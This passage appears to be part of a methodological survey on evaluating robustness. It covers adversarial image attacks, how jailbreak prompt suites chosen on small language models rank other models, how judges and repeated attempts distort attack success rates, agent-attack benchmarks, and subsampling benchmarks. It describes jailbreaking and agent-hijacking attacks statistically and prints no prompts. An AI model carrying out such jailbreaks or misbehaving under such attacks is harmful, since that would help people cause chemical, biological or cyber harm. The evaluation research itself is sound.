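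The saved images still rank the unseen models surprisingly well. Each of the table's four rows has three unseen models, which makes 12 pairs in total. The saved images put ten of these pairs in the same order as direct attacks do. The other two pairs both compare ResNet-50 with Swin-B, which differ by one image out of 500 under direct attack. So saved images can rank models that share a defence, even when they miss most of the failures. That ranking can't include the development model, though. ConvNeXt-B, for example, is the most robust of the four under direct attack but comes last on its own images.

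The ranking can still be unfair when some models within a family are more closely related than others. Wang and colleagues put several image encoders into the same question-answering system and attacked each one. Two adversarially trained encoders, TeCoA and SimCLIP, were nearly equal under direct attack, failing on 13.8% and 12.8% of questions. They differed clearly on images computed against a third encoder, FARE, failing on 7.0% and 11.6%. FARE and SimCLIP were both adversarially trained without labels, which may be why they share more weaknesses.

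Transfer was strongest among purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, here the same ResNet-50 in every case. Images computed through a fast diffusion purifier, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, caused errors at rates of 58% to 96% across eight other purifiers. The ranking of the purifiers still depended on the development model. With the fast diffusion purifier, the attack succeeded on 82.2% of images defended by JPEG compression and 91.2% of those defended by a diffusion purifier called SSNI, so JPEG looked safer. With a simple blurring filter as the development model, the rates were 39.4% for JPEG and 16.2% for SSNI, which reversed the order. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a perturbation computed through a weak filter relies on details that a stronger purifier removes.

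## Does a jailbreak suite chosen with small language models carry over to others?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to carry out a harmful request it would normally refuse. Programs that search for jailbreaks can be slow. Preparing one of them, even at half the recommended length, would have taken more than seven days on a data-centre GPU. Evaluators therefore run them on a few models and reuse the resulting prompts on others. Because these prompts are fixed, they can favour models that happen to fail differently from the ones used to find them. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, tested how well such prompts carry over from four small models to larger and newer ones.

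### Selecting 500 prompts

Zhang and colleagues took 200 harmful requests, or goals, from HarmBench, a public collection. They ran eight existing attack programs on four development models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network): Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. Four of the programs produced single messages, which formed one pool of candidate prompts, and the other four produced whole conversations, which formed a second pool. A larger language model judged whether each response fulfilled the harmful request.

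From each pool they built suites of 500 prompts in four ways. Random selection does not use the results on the development models. Selection by success count keeps the 500 prompts that broke the most of the four models, with ties settled at random. Selection balanced by goal cycles through the 200 goals, each time adding the prompt that breaks the most development models not yet broken on that goal. AutoAE's greedy rule for image attacks similarly counts only what each addition contributes. Combined selection takes the best prompt for each goal, then fills the other 300 places by success count.

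Zhang and colleagues judged the suites by their results on m unseen models:

- effectiveness = the attack success rate (the share of prompts that broke a model), averaged over the m models
- separability = the share of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals for attack success rate don't overlap
- coverage = the share of the 200 goals for which the suite has at least one prompt
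- versatility = the share of goals on which at least one prompt broke a model, averaged over the m models

The main tests used ten unseen models, which form 45 pairs. The table shows the results for single messages. All values are percentages except the number of pairs.

| Selection | Effectiveness | Separability | Pairs separated | Coverage | Versatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1 | 86.7 | 39 | 95.0 | 66.7 |
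| By success count | 81.8 | 71.1 | 32 | 77.5 | 66.9 |
| Balanced by goal | 73.3 | 84.4 | 38 | 100 | 85.4 |
| Combined | 80.3 | 75.6 | 34 | 100 | 81.0 |

Choosing prompts by success count raised effectiveness by almost 29 points over random selection from the same pool, so success on four small models helps predict success on others. But most of the extra successes were repeats on the same goals. The suite has no prompt for 45 of the 200 goals, and the average model failed on no more goals than it did with random prompts. An evaluator who wants to learn which kinds of request a model mishandles would do better with the balanced suite, despite its lower effectiveness.

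### Why the most effective suite separates fewer models

Scores bunch together near 100% when nearly every prompt breaks nearly every model. The success-count suite broke nine of the ten models on an average of about 90% of prompts, and at least six of those nine on more than 90%. It broke the tenth, a version of Llama 3 with an added defence called circuit breakers, on only 7.0%.

Sampling error shrinks near 100% too, but not fast enough to compensate. With 500 independent prompts and an attack success rate of p, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/500] on either side, which is 4.4 points at p = 50% and 2.6 points at p = 90%. Now suppose that a model's log-odds of failing, ln[p/(1 − p)], equal the strength of the prompt minus the resistance of the model. A small difference δ in resistance then changes p by about δ × p(1 − p). Dividing this by the width of the interval leaves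 a quantity proportional to:

δ × √[p(1 − p)]

The square root is 0.5 at p = 50%, 0.3 at 90% and 0.22 at 95%. Two models that score around 90% must therefore differ in resistance about 1.7 times as much as two models that score around 50% for the suite to distinguish them.

The other single-message suites that Zhang and colleagues tested fit this pattern. Four that were 48% to 64% effective each separated 39 or 40 pairs. The plain HarmBench requests, which were 18.4% effective, separated only 34, because scores also bunch together near zero.

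Among the conversation suites, however, combined selection had both the highest effectiveness (78.1%) and the highest separability (36 pairs). The balanced suite had an effectiveness of 64.0% and separated only 28 pairs. A suite can therefore sometimes have both high effectiveness and high separability, so evaluators need to measure separability instead of inferring it from effectiveness.

Separability is an imperfect guide to ranking. Requiring that confidence intervals not overlap is strict. For scores near 50%, two models must differ by 8.8 points, while a standard test for independent samples would need a difference of about 6.2. But the 500 prompts in the success-count suite cover only 155 goals. A model that fails on one version of a request is likely to fail on another, so a bootstrap that resamples individual prompts would give intervals that are too narrow.

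A suite can confidently separate two models and still rank them in the wrong order. If its prompts exploit a weakness that one model shares with a development model, that model will score worse than an equally robust model that lacks the weakness, and the pair will count towards separability. So the 39 pairs that the random suite separates are not evidence that it ranks models better than the success-count suite does.

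### How unseen were the unseen models?

Zhang and colleagues tested the success-count suite more widely, on 13 models in five groups. More than half of these models belong to, or derive from, the same family as a development model.

| Group | Models | Related to a development model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B | 2 of 2 |
| Newer generation | Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B | 2 of 2 |
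| Other families | Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4, GPT-4o | 0 of 3 |
| Reasoning models | QwQ-32B, o1, R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 1 of 3 |
| Specialised models | Med-RLVR 3B (medicine), CodeLlama 7B (programming), TxGemma 9B (drug development) | 2 of 3 |

The suite's jailbreaks succeeded on more than 60% of prompts for each of the 13 unseen models, including OpenAI's o1, which is much more capable than any of the four development models used to choose the suite. Ten of the 13 had a higher attack success rate than the development models' average, although Llama 2 7B lowers that average because it refuses unusually often. The 13 don't include the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, so the 60% figure describes models without that kind of special defence.

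To look for bias, Zhang and colleagues removed one family at a time from the development models, selected a new suite, and checked two unseen models related to the removed family. Rank 1 means the lowest attack success rate.

| Family removed | Unseen relative | Attack success rate | Rank out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8 → 93.6 | 6 → 6 |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7.0 → 5.6 | 1 → 1 |
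| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2 → 88.6 | 5 → 4 |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4 → 96.8 | 8 → 8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of significant bias. All four rates fell, which would happen if the original suite were slightly unfair to relatives of the development models. But removing a family also weakens the suite for every model, since effectiveness rose with the number of development models. The changes in the unrelated models' scores would show which explanation is right. Three of the four relatives also score above 90%, where most prompts work regardless of their source, so the test had little chance of revealing a bias.

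*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how large the bias could be, though for much smaller models. The study started from 75 base models with a billion parameters each, built from 25 collections of training data with three training runs per collection that differed only in their random seed. Each base model then received the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

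For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues chose the 10% of jailbreak prompts that most often broke the first model and measured how often those prompts broke the second. They chose the prompts using one sample of the first model's responses and measured its break rate on a separate sample, so chance successes during selection could not inflate that rate.

| What the two models share | Success on the second model, relative to the first | Correlation of success rates across all prompts |
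|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 99.4% | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but a different run | 93.1% | 0.811 |
| Neither | 91.9% | 0.779 |

Prompts chosen on one model kept most of their effect on unrelated models, which agrees with the high effectiveness reported in *Jailbreak Distillation*. But they worked about 7% less often on a model from another training run, even when the training data were identical. This is a loss of about six points for prompts that succeed 90% of the time on the first model. At least six of the ten models in the main tests of *Jailbreak Distillation* score within ten points of one another, so a six-point advantage could move a model several places in the ranking.

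Selecting on four models should reduce the bias. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of three base models with other public data, and the correlation fell by almost the same amount from the first kind of pair to the second (0.178, against 0.175 before), so the result doesn't depend on one set of safety data. However, the two models in each pair used for the table shared their safety training, which models from different developers rarely do. Still, a shared base model seems to matter far more than similar training data. CodeLlama 7B derives from Llama 2 and TxGemma 9B from Gemma 2. Each is the same size as a development model from its family, so it may share that model's base. Neither was among the ten models that Zhang and colleagues ranked when they removed families.

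Chang and colleagues' results are also evidence against keeping only the strongest attack. The best of 91 reusable jailbreak templates for a given model was still the best in 67% of model pairs after the safety training was repeated, but in only 27% after a new training run on the same data. A suite with hundreds of prompts from several attack methods depends much less on any one template.

### Stable rankings are not necessarily correct

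Zhang and colleagues also varied how they built the success-count suite and used Kendall's tau to compare each variant's ranking of the ten unseen models with the original ranking. For the variant in the last row, they excluded all the original prompts and selected a new suite from the rest of the pool.

| Change to the suite | τ | Swapped pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts instead of 500 | 0.956 | 1 |
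| No Gemma model in development | 0.911 | 2 |
| No OLMo model in development | 0.911 | 2 |
| No Llama models in development | 0.867 | 3 |
| None of the original prompts | 0.822 | 4 |

Four swapped pairs is a good result for two suites that share no prompts. The model with circuit breakers makes the result look slightly better than it is, because that model is so far ahead of the rest that its nine pairs are easy to order correctly. If all four swaps are among the other nine models, τ for those nine is 0.78.

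However, each τ compares one version of the suite with another. All the versions use the same 200 goals, attack methods and judge, and most use the same development models. Any error from these shared parts will appear in every version and leave τ high. Similarly, repeated runs of APGD-CE would probably rank the image classifiers from the first section in nearly the same order, with the same wrong model in first place. The values from 0.822 to 0.956 therefore measure stability and can't be compared with the τ of 0.99 between AutoAE and AutoAttack.

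Testing whether the ranking is correct would require attacking each of the ten models directly with strong methods and comparing the two rankings. Zhang and colleagues point out that such evaluations use different prompts and unequal amounts of computation on different models, and that small changes in the set-up can change the success rate a lot. These problems are good reasons to use a fixed suite, but they also mean that there is no reliable ranking to check the suite against.

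### Why language models have no agreed reference

Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded is more subjective than judging whether AutoAttack succeeded against an image classifier, which mostly requires checking that the image is within the permitted limit and the predicted class is wrong. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe three definitions of jailbreak success in use: the model doesn't explicitly refuse, it makes a real attempt to respond, or its response fulfils the harmful purpose. They say the lack of a standard definition is one reason they could not always reproduce published success rates.

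The choice of judge can change which model looks safer, as it did in one comparison in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which applied eight judging methods to identical responses. That experiment covered only two models and two attacks, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The judge can also have a large effect on the scores. Chang and colleagues' automatic judge gave an average success rate of 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after they corrected it using a sample of responses labelled by people.

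Let α be a model's true attack success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

measured rate = hα + f(1 − α) = f + (h − f)α

Let h be the share of successful jailbreaks that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed ones that it counts as successful. If h and f are the same for every model and h is larger than f, the scores rank the models correctly even when every score is wrong. But f can differ between models, for example because some give responses that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful. Suppose h is 90% for two models. Model A has a true success rate of 20% and an f of 15%, so its measured rate is 30%. Model B has a true rate of 25% and an f of 5%, so its measured rate is 26%. Model A therefore appears less robust than Model B, although it is more robust.

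Mistakes of this kind by the judge also mean that a language model's measured score, unlike an image classifier's, isn't an upper bound on its robustness. The model can look either more or less robust than it is, and adding attacks doesn't necessarily make the score more accurate.

The number of attempts matters as well. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. A rate for single attempts and a rate for the best of many attempts estimate different things, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a prompt works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

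1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose that model A always fails on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt. With one attempt per prompt, B looks safer, with a failure rate of 10% against A's 20%. After ten attempts per prompt, A's rate is still 20%, but B's has risen to 65%. Each ranking is correct for an attacker who makes that many attempts, and there is no standard number of attempts for a reference evaluation to assume.

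Settings can have the same effect within a single model. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, each prompt should always succeed or always fail, like the prompts for model A. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature on 100 harmful prompts. The single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more spread out. Two evaluators using different temperatures could therefore agree on the single-attempt rate but disagree widely once they allow repeated attempts. System prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, add further variation.

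*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that Chouldechova and colleagues' diagnosis doesn't quantify how much evidence is missing. That is fair, and the invented examples above don't quantify it either. They show that these choices can reverse a ranking, but how often this happens with real models is an open question.

Measuring what an attack costs is one way to account for an attacker's patience. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried, and testers found no general-purpose jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. These estimates are closer to what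 a defender needs to know than a success rate on fixed prompts, but the testers may have missed a cheaper attack, and the estimates still depend on how success is defined.

Fixed suites avoid some of these problems. *Jailbreak Distillation* tests every model with the same prompts and the same judge, so its scores are more comparable than those from separate attacks on each model. But the scores measure performance on 500 fixed prompts, and we would need further evidence to conclude that they reflect resistance to an attacker who can write new ones.

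### Suites cut from larger collections

Two later suites also select a small number of attacks from a larger supply, using more varied development models. One is the b3 benchmark from *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models that run agents, programs that can use tools such as email or a code editor. Its attacks come from an online game in which people tried to make such agents misbehave. Each player faced one of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Players produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded.

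Bazinska and colleagues ran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the 210 with the best average scores. They then ranked 34 models, including the original seven. For most tasks, a fixed formula scores the result, for instance by comparing an email the agent sent with the one the attacker wanted. This avoids much of the disagreement between judges, but it works only when the attacker's goal is that specific.

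Their checks on the ranking are more thorough than those in *Jailbreak Distillation*. In one, they excluded each model's scores on attacks that players had originally written against it, and the ranking didn't change. That result is reassuring, but the check removes only part of the possible bias, because each model also helped to choose attacks written against the other six.

Bazinska and colleagues also designed ten new agent scenarios and had a language model adapt the attacks to them. The new ranking of models correlated with the original at Spearman's ρ = 0.75. When they adapted the attacks back to the original scenarios, ρ was only 0.57, so the quality the attacks lost in rewriting changed the ranking more than the new scenarios did. A suite of weak attacks may therefore rank models differently from a suite of strong ones, even when the tasks are identical.

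Bazinska and colleagues add that about 97% of random rankings would agree less well than 0.75, and about 90% less well than 0.57. One in ten random rankings would reach 0.57 with seven models, compared with fewer than one in a thousand with 34. The check therefore appears to cover only seven models, the same number as the development models, and may provide no evidence about the other 27.

Maple and colleagues chose the attacks and the harmful requests separately for their benchmark for MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLCommons (2026) had earlier published a classification of jailbreaks by mechanism, so that a suite could cover every main type. For each attack, Maple and colleagues tried a range of settings on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and kept the settings with the highest success rates.

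To choose the harmful requests, they ran about 12,000 candidates on 12 systems without any jailbreak. They kept requests that drew an unsafe response from at least two systems, then favoured those that most systems handled safely. Two people picked the final 264. Favouring requests that most systems handle safely leaves room for a jailbreak to increase unsafe responses, whereas a suite of the most successful prompts pushes scores towards the maximum.

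Maple and colleagues meant to exclude any model used to build the attacks, but discovered too late that Qwen 2.5 7B was also one of the eight systems they scored. One of the 11 attacks in the results used it to write prompts. They calculate that leaving out this attack would lower Qwen's unsafe-response rate R by at most (1 − R)/10, or six points if R is 40%, and that its grade would stay the same. They acknowledge that Qwen was also used to choose the settings, which could affect all the attacks and isn't covered by this limit. Three more of the eight systems, two from Google and one from DeepSeek, come from companies whose models were used to choose the settings.

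On average, the attacks raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was about 21 points for the three smaller systems, which implies almost no increase for the five larger ones. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. By contrast, all 39 models that MLCommons tested in an earlier version of the benchmark did worse under attack than on its ordinary safety test.

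The larger systems may be truly robust. Maple and colleagues also suggest that these systems may have failed to understand the altered prompts or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, and that the judge's errors may contribute. The choice of settings could also contribute, because two of the three models used to choose them were small. Eight systems are too few to show how much each of these possible causes matters.

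| Suite | Models that guided selection | What they selected | Models scored | Check on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreak Distillation* | 4 | 500 prompts | 10 and 13, all held out | Other versions of the same suite |
| b3 | 7 | 210 attacks | 34, including the 7 | Other selections and adapted attacks |
| MLCommons 1.0 | 3 for attacks, 12 for requests | Attack settings and 264 requests | 8, including 1 of the 3 | No such step in the procedure |

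None of these checks compares a suite's ranking of unseen models with a separate, stronger evaluation. Existing data would allow a partial test. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a collection of complete responses from 79 models to 2,622 attack prompts. An evaluator could use some of the models to select a few hundred prompts, rank the remaining models on those prompts, and compute τ between that ranking and the same models' ranking on all the other prompts. The test would be partial because both rankings would still depend on fixed prompts, but they would share no prompts, and the ranked models would have had no part in the selection.

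## Does careful selection still help when the new models are stronger?

New models are usually stronger than the ones used to choose a suite. The 500 jailbreak prompts in *Jailbreak Distillation* worked on newer and larger models, but there was no reference for checking the ranking they gave. Accuracy benchmarks have such a reference because public leaderboards record many models' results on every question. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used these records to test how well 50 questions from a benchmark predict a new model's score on the whole benchmark.

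The test covered 19 benchmarks, with 83 to 448 models on each. Eighteen test language models on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law, and the nineteenth is ImageNet. Each prediction method could use the development models' results on every item, but the new model's results on only 50.

### Eleven ways to predict a score from 50 items

The simplest method draws 50 items at random and reports the new model's average on them. It doesn't use the development models, so its only error comes from which items happen to be drawn.

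A second method also draws 50 random items, but uses regression to learn how results on those items relate to the full score. Each development model provides one training example: its 50 results and its score on the whole benchmark. The regression gives each item a weight, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Four variants choose the items or fill in the missing results differently. One tries 10,000 random samples and keeps the sample that predicts best in cross-validation.

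Anchor points are items chosen to represent groups of similar items. The method sorts items into 50 groups, putting items together when mostly the same development models got them right, and takes one item from each group. If a group contains 30 of 1,000 items, its representative counts for 3% of the predicted score. A variant uses regression to predict the new model's results on the items it didn't answer.

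Item response theory comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ gets an item right with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(β − αθ))

Here β is the item's difficulty, and α is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The development models' results determine α and β for every item. The new model's 50 answers then give an estimate of its θ, which the formula uses to calculate the model's expected results on the remaining items. Zhang and colleagues tested this method alone and combined with anchor points.

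They also introduced a method based on augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), a statistical technique for correcting biased predictions. It also uses regression, but the training examples are the 50 items instead of the development models. For each item, the inputs are the development models' results and the output is whether the new model got it right. The fitted rule then predicts the new model's result on every item. With N items in the benchmark and n in the sample, the estimate is:

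actual average on sample + [(N − n)/N] × (predicted average on the rest − predicted average on sample)

Suppose a new model gets 35 of 50 sampled items right, or 70%, on a benchmark of 1,000. The rule predicts 62% on those 50 items and 58% on the other 950, which suggests that the sample was slightly easy. The estimate is 70 + 0.95 × (58 − 62) = 66.2%. The rule's prediction for the sample was eight points too low, but this does little harm because the formula uses only the difference between the two predictions. The example exaggerates this error to show how it cancels; a regression fitted to the 50 results would normally match their average more closely. If the development models' results don't help predict the new model's, the two predictions will be about equal, and AIPW will give roughly the plain average.

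### Similar models and stronger models

Zhang and colleagues split the models in two ways. For interpolation, they chose three quarters of the models at random as development models and predicted the rest. For extrapolation, they used the weaker half to predict the top 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average estimation gap in percentage points.

| Method | Random split, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
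|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Regression that selects its own items (lasso) | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Items and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Random sample, principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
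| Anchor points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the new models resemble the development models, nearly every method beats the plain average, but choosing the items carefully adds little. Regression on one random sample has a gap of 2.9 points, and searching through 10,000 samples lowers it only to 2.7.

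When the new models are stronger, only AIPW beats the plain average, and it does so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The method that searches 10,000 samples does worse than the plain average on all 19. Using more items doesn't make the regressions accurate. With 200 items, regression on a random sample is still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for averaging the same number of items.

A simplified calculation shows how the same regression can help in one case and harm in the other. Suppose the development models' scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the luck of a 50-item draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 7 points. When a model's sample average is x, the best linear prediction of its full score is:

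50 + [8²/(8² + 7²)] × (x − 50) = 50 + 0.57 × (x − 50)

The formula pulls every model's predicted score towards 50%. For models from the same population, this cuts the average error from about 5.6 points to 4.2, because an unusually high sample average is probably partly luck. But a much stronger model with a true score of 80% will average about 80% on the sample, and the formula will predict 67%.

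Noise can't be the only cause, because using 200 items would halve it and reduce this error to about 5 points, well below the 11.1 that Zhang and colleagues found. Another likely cause is that the regression is fitted on too few models. On the benchmarks with 83 models, it estimates as many as 200 weights from about 41 development models, and the penalty on large weights pulls predictions further towards the average.

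AIPW avoids most of this error because its regression is fitted to the new model's own answers. Item response theory is also fairly accurate, perhaps because its estimate of the new model's ability, θ, can be higher than that of every development model.

These gaps don't show how well each method ranks the new models. If the regression pulls all the strong models down by the same proportion, their order won't change. The underestimates cause harm when a leaderboard combines predicted scores with scores from the full test suite. In the example above, the formula predicts 58.5% for a new model that truly scores 65%, which puts it below an old model with a measured score of 60%.

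### Why similarity to the development models matters

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the development models. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most items even if their mistakes are unrelated. If their accuracies are p and q, the agreement expected by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The similarity of two models is then:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

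Two models that are both 80% accurate would agree by chance on 68% of items. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A new model's similarity is its average similarity to all the development models.

For almost every method except the plain average, less similar models had larger gaps. For regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and the gap was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues first divided each gap by the standard deviation of the model's item results, because a model that gets nearly everything right or wrong is easier to estimate by any method. AIPW also did worse on less similar models because its regression was less informative about them.

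A stronger model will solve some items that all the weaker ones failed. Suppose every development model fails the same 200 of 1,000 items. Because the results on these items are identical, the anchor-point method groups them together and picks one item to represent them, worth 20% of the score. A new model that solves half of the 200 should get 10 points for them, but it will get either 0 or 20. The development models' results can't help, because they don't show which of the 200 items are easier.

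New models can also differ from earlier ones in ways other than strength. *ProEval* (2026) grouped models by their results on a set of arithmetic problems, and three models fell outside the main group. When the new model was one of these three, the other models' results predicted its score poorly. An evaluator can check for such outliers before relying on predictions, but the new model must first answer enough items to be placed in a group.

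### How much a larger random sample is worth

An evaluator can also test more items. Doubling a random sample halves the variance of its average, which cuts the typical error by about 29%. For a large benchmark, AIPW can reduce the variance by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual results on individual items. To match a doubled sample, AIPW would need a ρ of at least 0.71, which is a high correlation for predictions about single answers.

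Zhang and colleagues found that AIPW's gap was 30.4% smaller than the plain average's on randomly split models, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.72. On stronger models, it was 12.6% smaller, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.49. A plain random sample of about 66 items would therefore have been as accurate on the stronger models as AIPW with 50.

In Zhang and colleagues' averages for stronger models, no method with 50 items beat a random sample of 100. The random sample gave a gap of 3.1 points, and the best method gave 4.0. For randomly split models, three methods with 50 items did beat the larger random sample, with gaps between 2.7 and 3.0 points against 3.3. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that no method beats a random sample twice as large, even on randomly split models. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images also beat the plain average of 100 random images, although the larger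 sample was better for the models least similar to the development models.

Other work suggests that selection can help more with similar models than these results imply. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* picks questions that are informative about the total score but don't duplicate one another. With 30 development models, this gave smaller errors and a higher Kendall's τ than regression on random questions, but it worked poorly with very few development models. A more flexible regression also improved the predictions from anchor points and item response theory, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the prediction step matters a lot.

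Whether selection beats a random sample also depends on the selection method. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared several on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Averaged over six sample sizes, the error was 3.9 points for random subsets, 3.3 for a method based on item response theory and 5.0 for anchor points. The two versions of SparseEval had errors of 9.7 and 18.7 points. The paper's own method, BestRand, had the lowest error, at 2.9.

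### What carries over to robust accuracy

The argument for random sampling applies to robustness too, although none of the 19 benchmarks involves an attacker. Robust accuracy is also an average of yes-or-no results, one per image, so a random subset of images gives an unbiased estimate of any model's reference robust accuracy, however strong or unusual the model.

An evaluator can safely choose images at random, but a random subset of attacks may overstate robustness, because dropping attacks can only raise a score. The attacks that are kept need to be strong.

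Attacks selected on weak models can still be useful on stronger ones, despite the failure of the regressions. AutoAE selected its attacks on dated defences and still ranked the leading defences almost exactly as AutoAttack did. It ran those attacks on the new models and counted the errors, so it didn't have to infer their results from those of older models. The regressions' failure is a warning about methods that attack a new model on a few images and predict the rest of its results from earlier defences. These methods might do better than the regressions did on language models, because most leading defences are variants of adversarial training and probably fail on similar images, but a new kind of defence would remove that advantage.

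Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) provide direct evidence on random subsets of images in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Their defence, the diffusion purifier DiffPure, takes so much computation to attack that they tested it and earlier defences on one random set of 512 CIFAR-10 images. For 11 of the earlier defences, they compared AutoAttack scores on this subset with those on RobustBench.

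| Defence, by first author and year | RobustBench | 512 images |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi, 2021, large, extra data | 66.58 | 68.56 |
| Gowal, 2021, large | 66.11 | 66.60 |
| Gowal, 2020, large, extra data | 65.88 | 66.02 |
| Rebuffi, 2021, large | 64.25 | 64.46 |
| Gowal, 2021 | 63.44 | 65.24 |
| Gowal, 2020, extra data | 62.80 | 62.70 |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | 60.75 | 61.72 |
| Wu, 2020, extra data | 60.04 | 62.11 |
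| Zhang, 2020, extra data | 59.64 | 59.96 |
| Gowal, 2020, large | 57.20 | 59.57 |
| Wu, 2020 | 56.17 | 59.18 |

The average gap is 1.2 points, and only 2 of the 55 pairs change order, which gives a τ of 0.93. The models in those two pairs differ by 0.71 and 0.81 points on RobustBench, and by two and four images on the subset.

The ranking is more accurate than the uncertainty of each score would suggest. With 512 images, the standard error of a single score is about 2.1 points. However, all the defences were tested on the same images, and ten of the 11 scored higher on the subset than on RobustBench. The images were therefore probably a little easier than average, which would raise the scores without affecting the ranking. After the average excess is subtracted, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of only 1.1 points.

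Even so, 512 images are too few to separate close rivals. If two defences give different results on 10% of images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points. An evaluator would need about 2,900 of the 10,000 images to predict the difference on the full test set with a standard error of half a point. Under the ℓ2 norm, Nie and colleagues report 80.60% for the larger DiffPure model and 80.86% for a rival, a difference of little more than one image. Under ℓ∞, DiffPure's lead of 5.44 points over the best comparable smaller model is too large to attribute to the choice of images, although the attack may have been too weak.

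### Using a model's own confidence to fill in the rest

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, also attack a small random sample, but predict the remaining results from the model's logit margins. An image's logit margin is the difference between the classifier's two highest output scores. If images with small margins also need the smallest perturbations to be misclassified, the margin can be used to identify vulnerable images without attacking them.

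The method attacks 500 random images and uses the results to choose a cut-off for the logit margin. It then runs the model once on each of the 10,000 test images and counts the images that the model classifies correctly with a margin above the cut-off. For most of the adversarially trained models tested, the resulting estimate came close to the robust accuracy measured on the full test set. For some, attacking 100 images was enough.

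The method needs no development models, so a new model's strength is not a problem in itself. But it does depend on the model's margins reflecting its vulnerability. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, comparing logit margins with the size of the smallest successful perturbation on each image. Most CIFAR-10 models had a τ between about 0.7 and 0.8, but τ was only 0.28 for MMA, one of the defences on which Mao and colleagues tested their attack chains, and 0.43 for a 2023 model by Xu and colleagues. The estimates of robust accuracy were inaccurate for both.

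An evaluator could spot such models by computing τ on the 500 attacked images before trusting the estimate. The evaluator could also use the logit margin as the predictor in the AIPW formula. If the margin was misleading, the actual results on the 500 images would then correct for it, and the estimate would be about as good as the plain average.

Even with the correction, using a poor predictor can require slightly more labelled data than using none. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which inspired the AIPW method, includes an analysis of deforestation with a deliberately poor predictor. Detecting the effect took 40 labelled data points with the predictor and 35 without it.

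### Older models that predict newer ones

Dividing models by strength, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a harsh test because it leaves out the middle 20% of models. Splits by release date are more realistic. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 recent language models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. They estimate the missing scores from the known ones with a method called BenchPress, which they base on the assumption that two numbers per model explain most of its scores.

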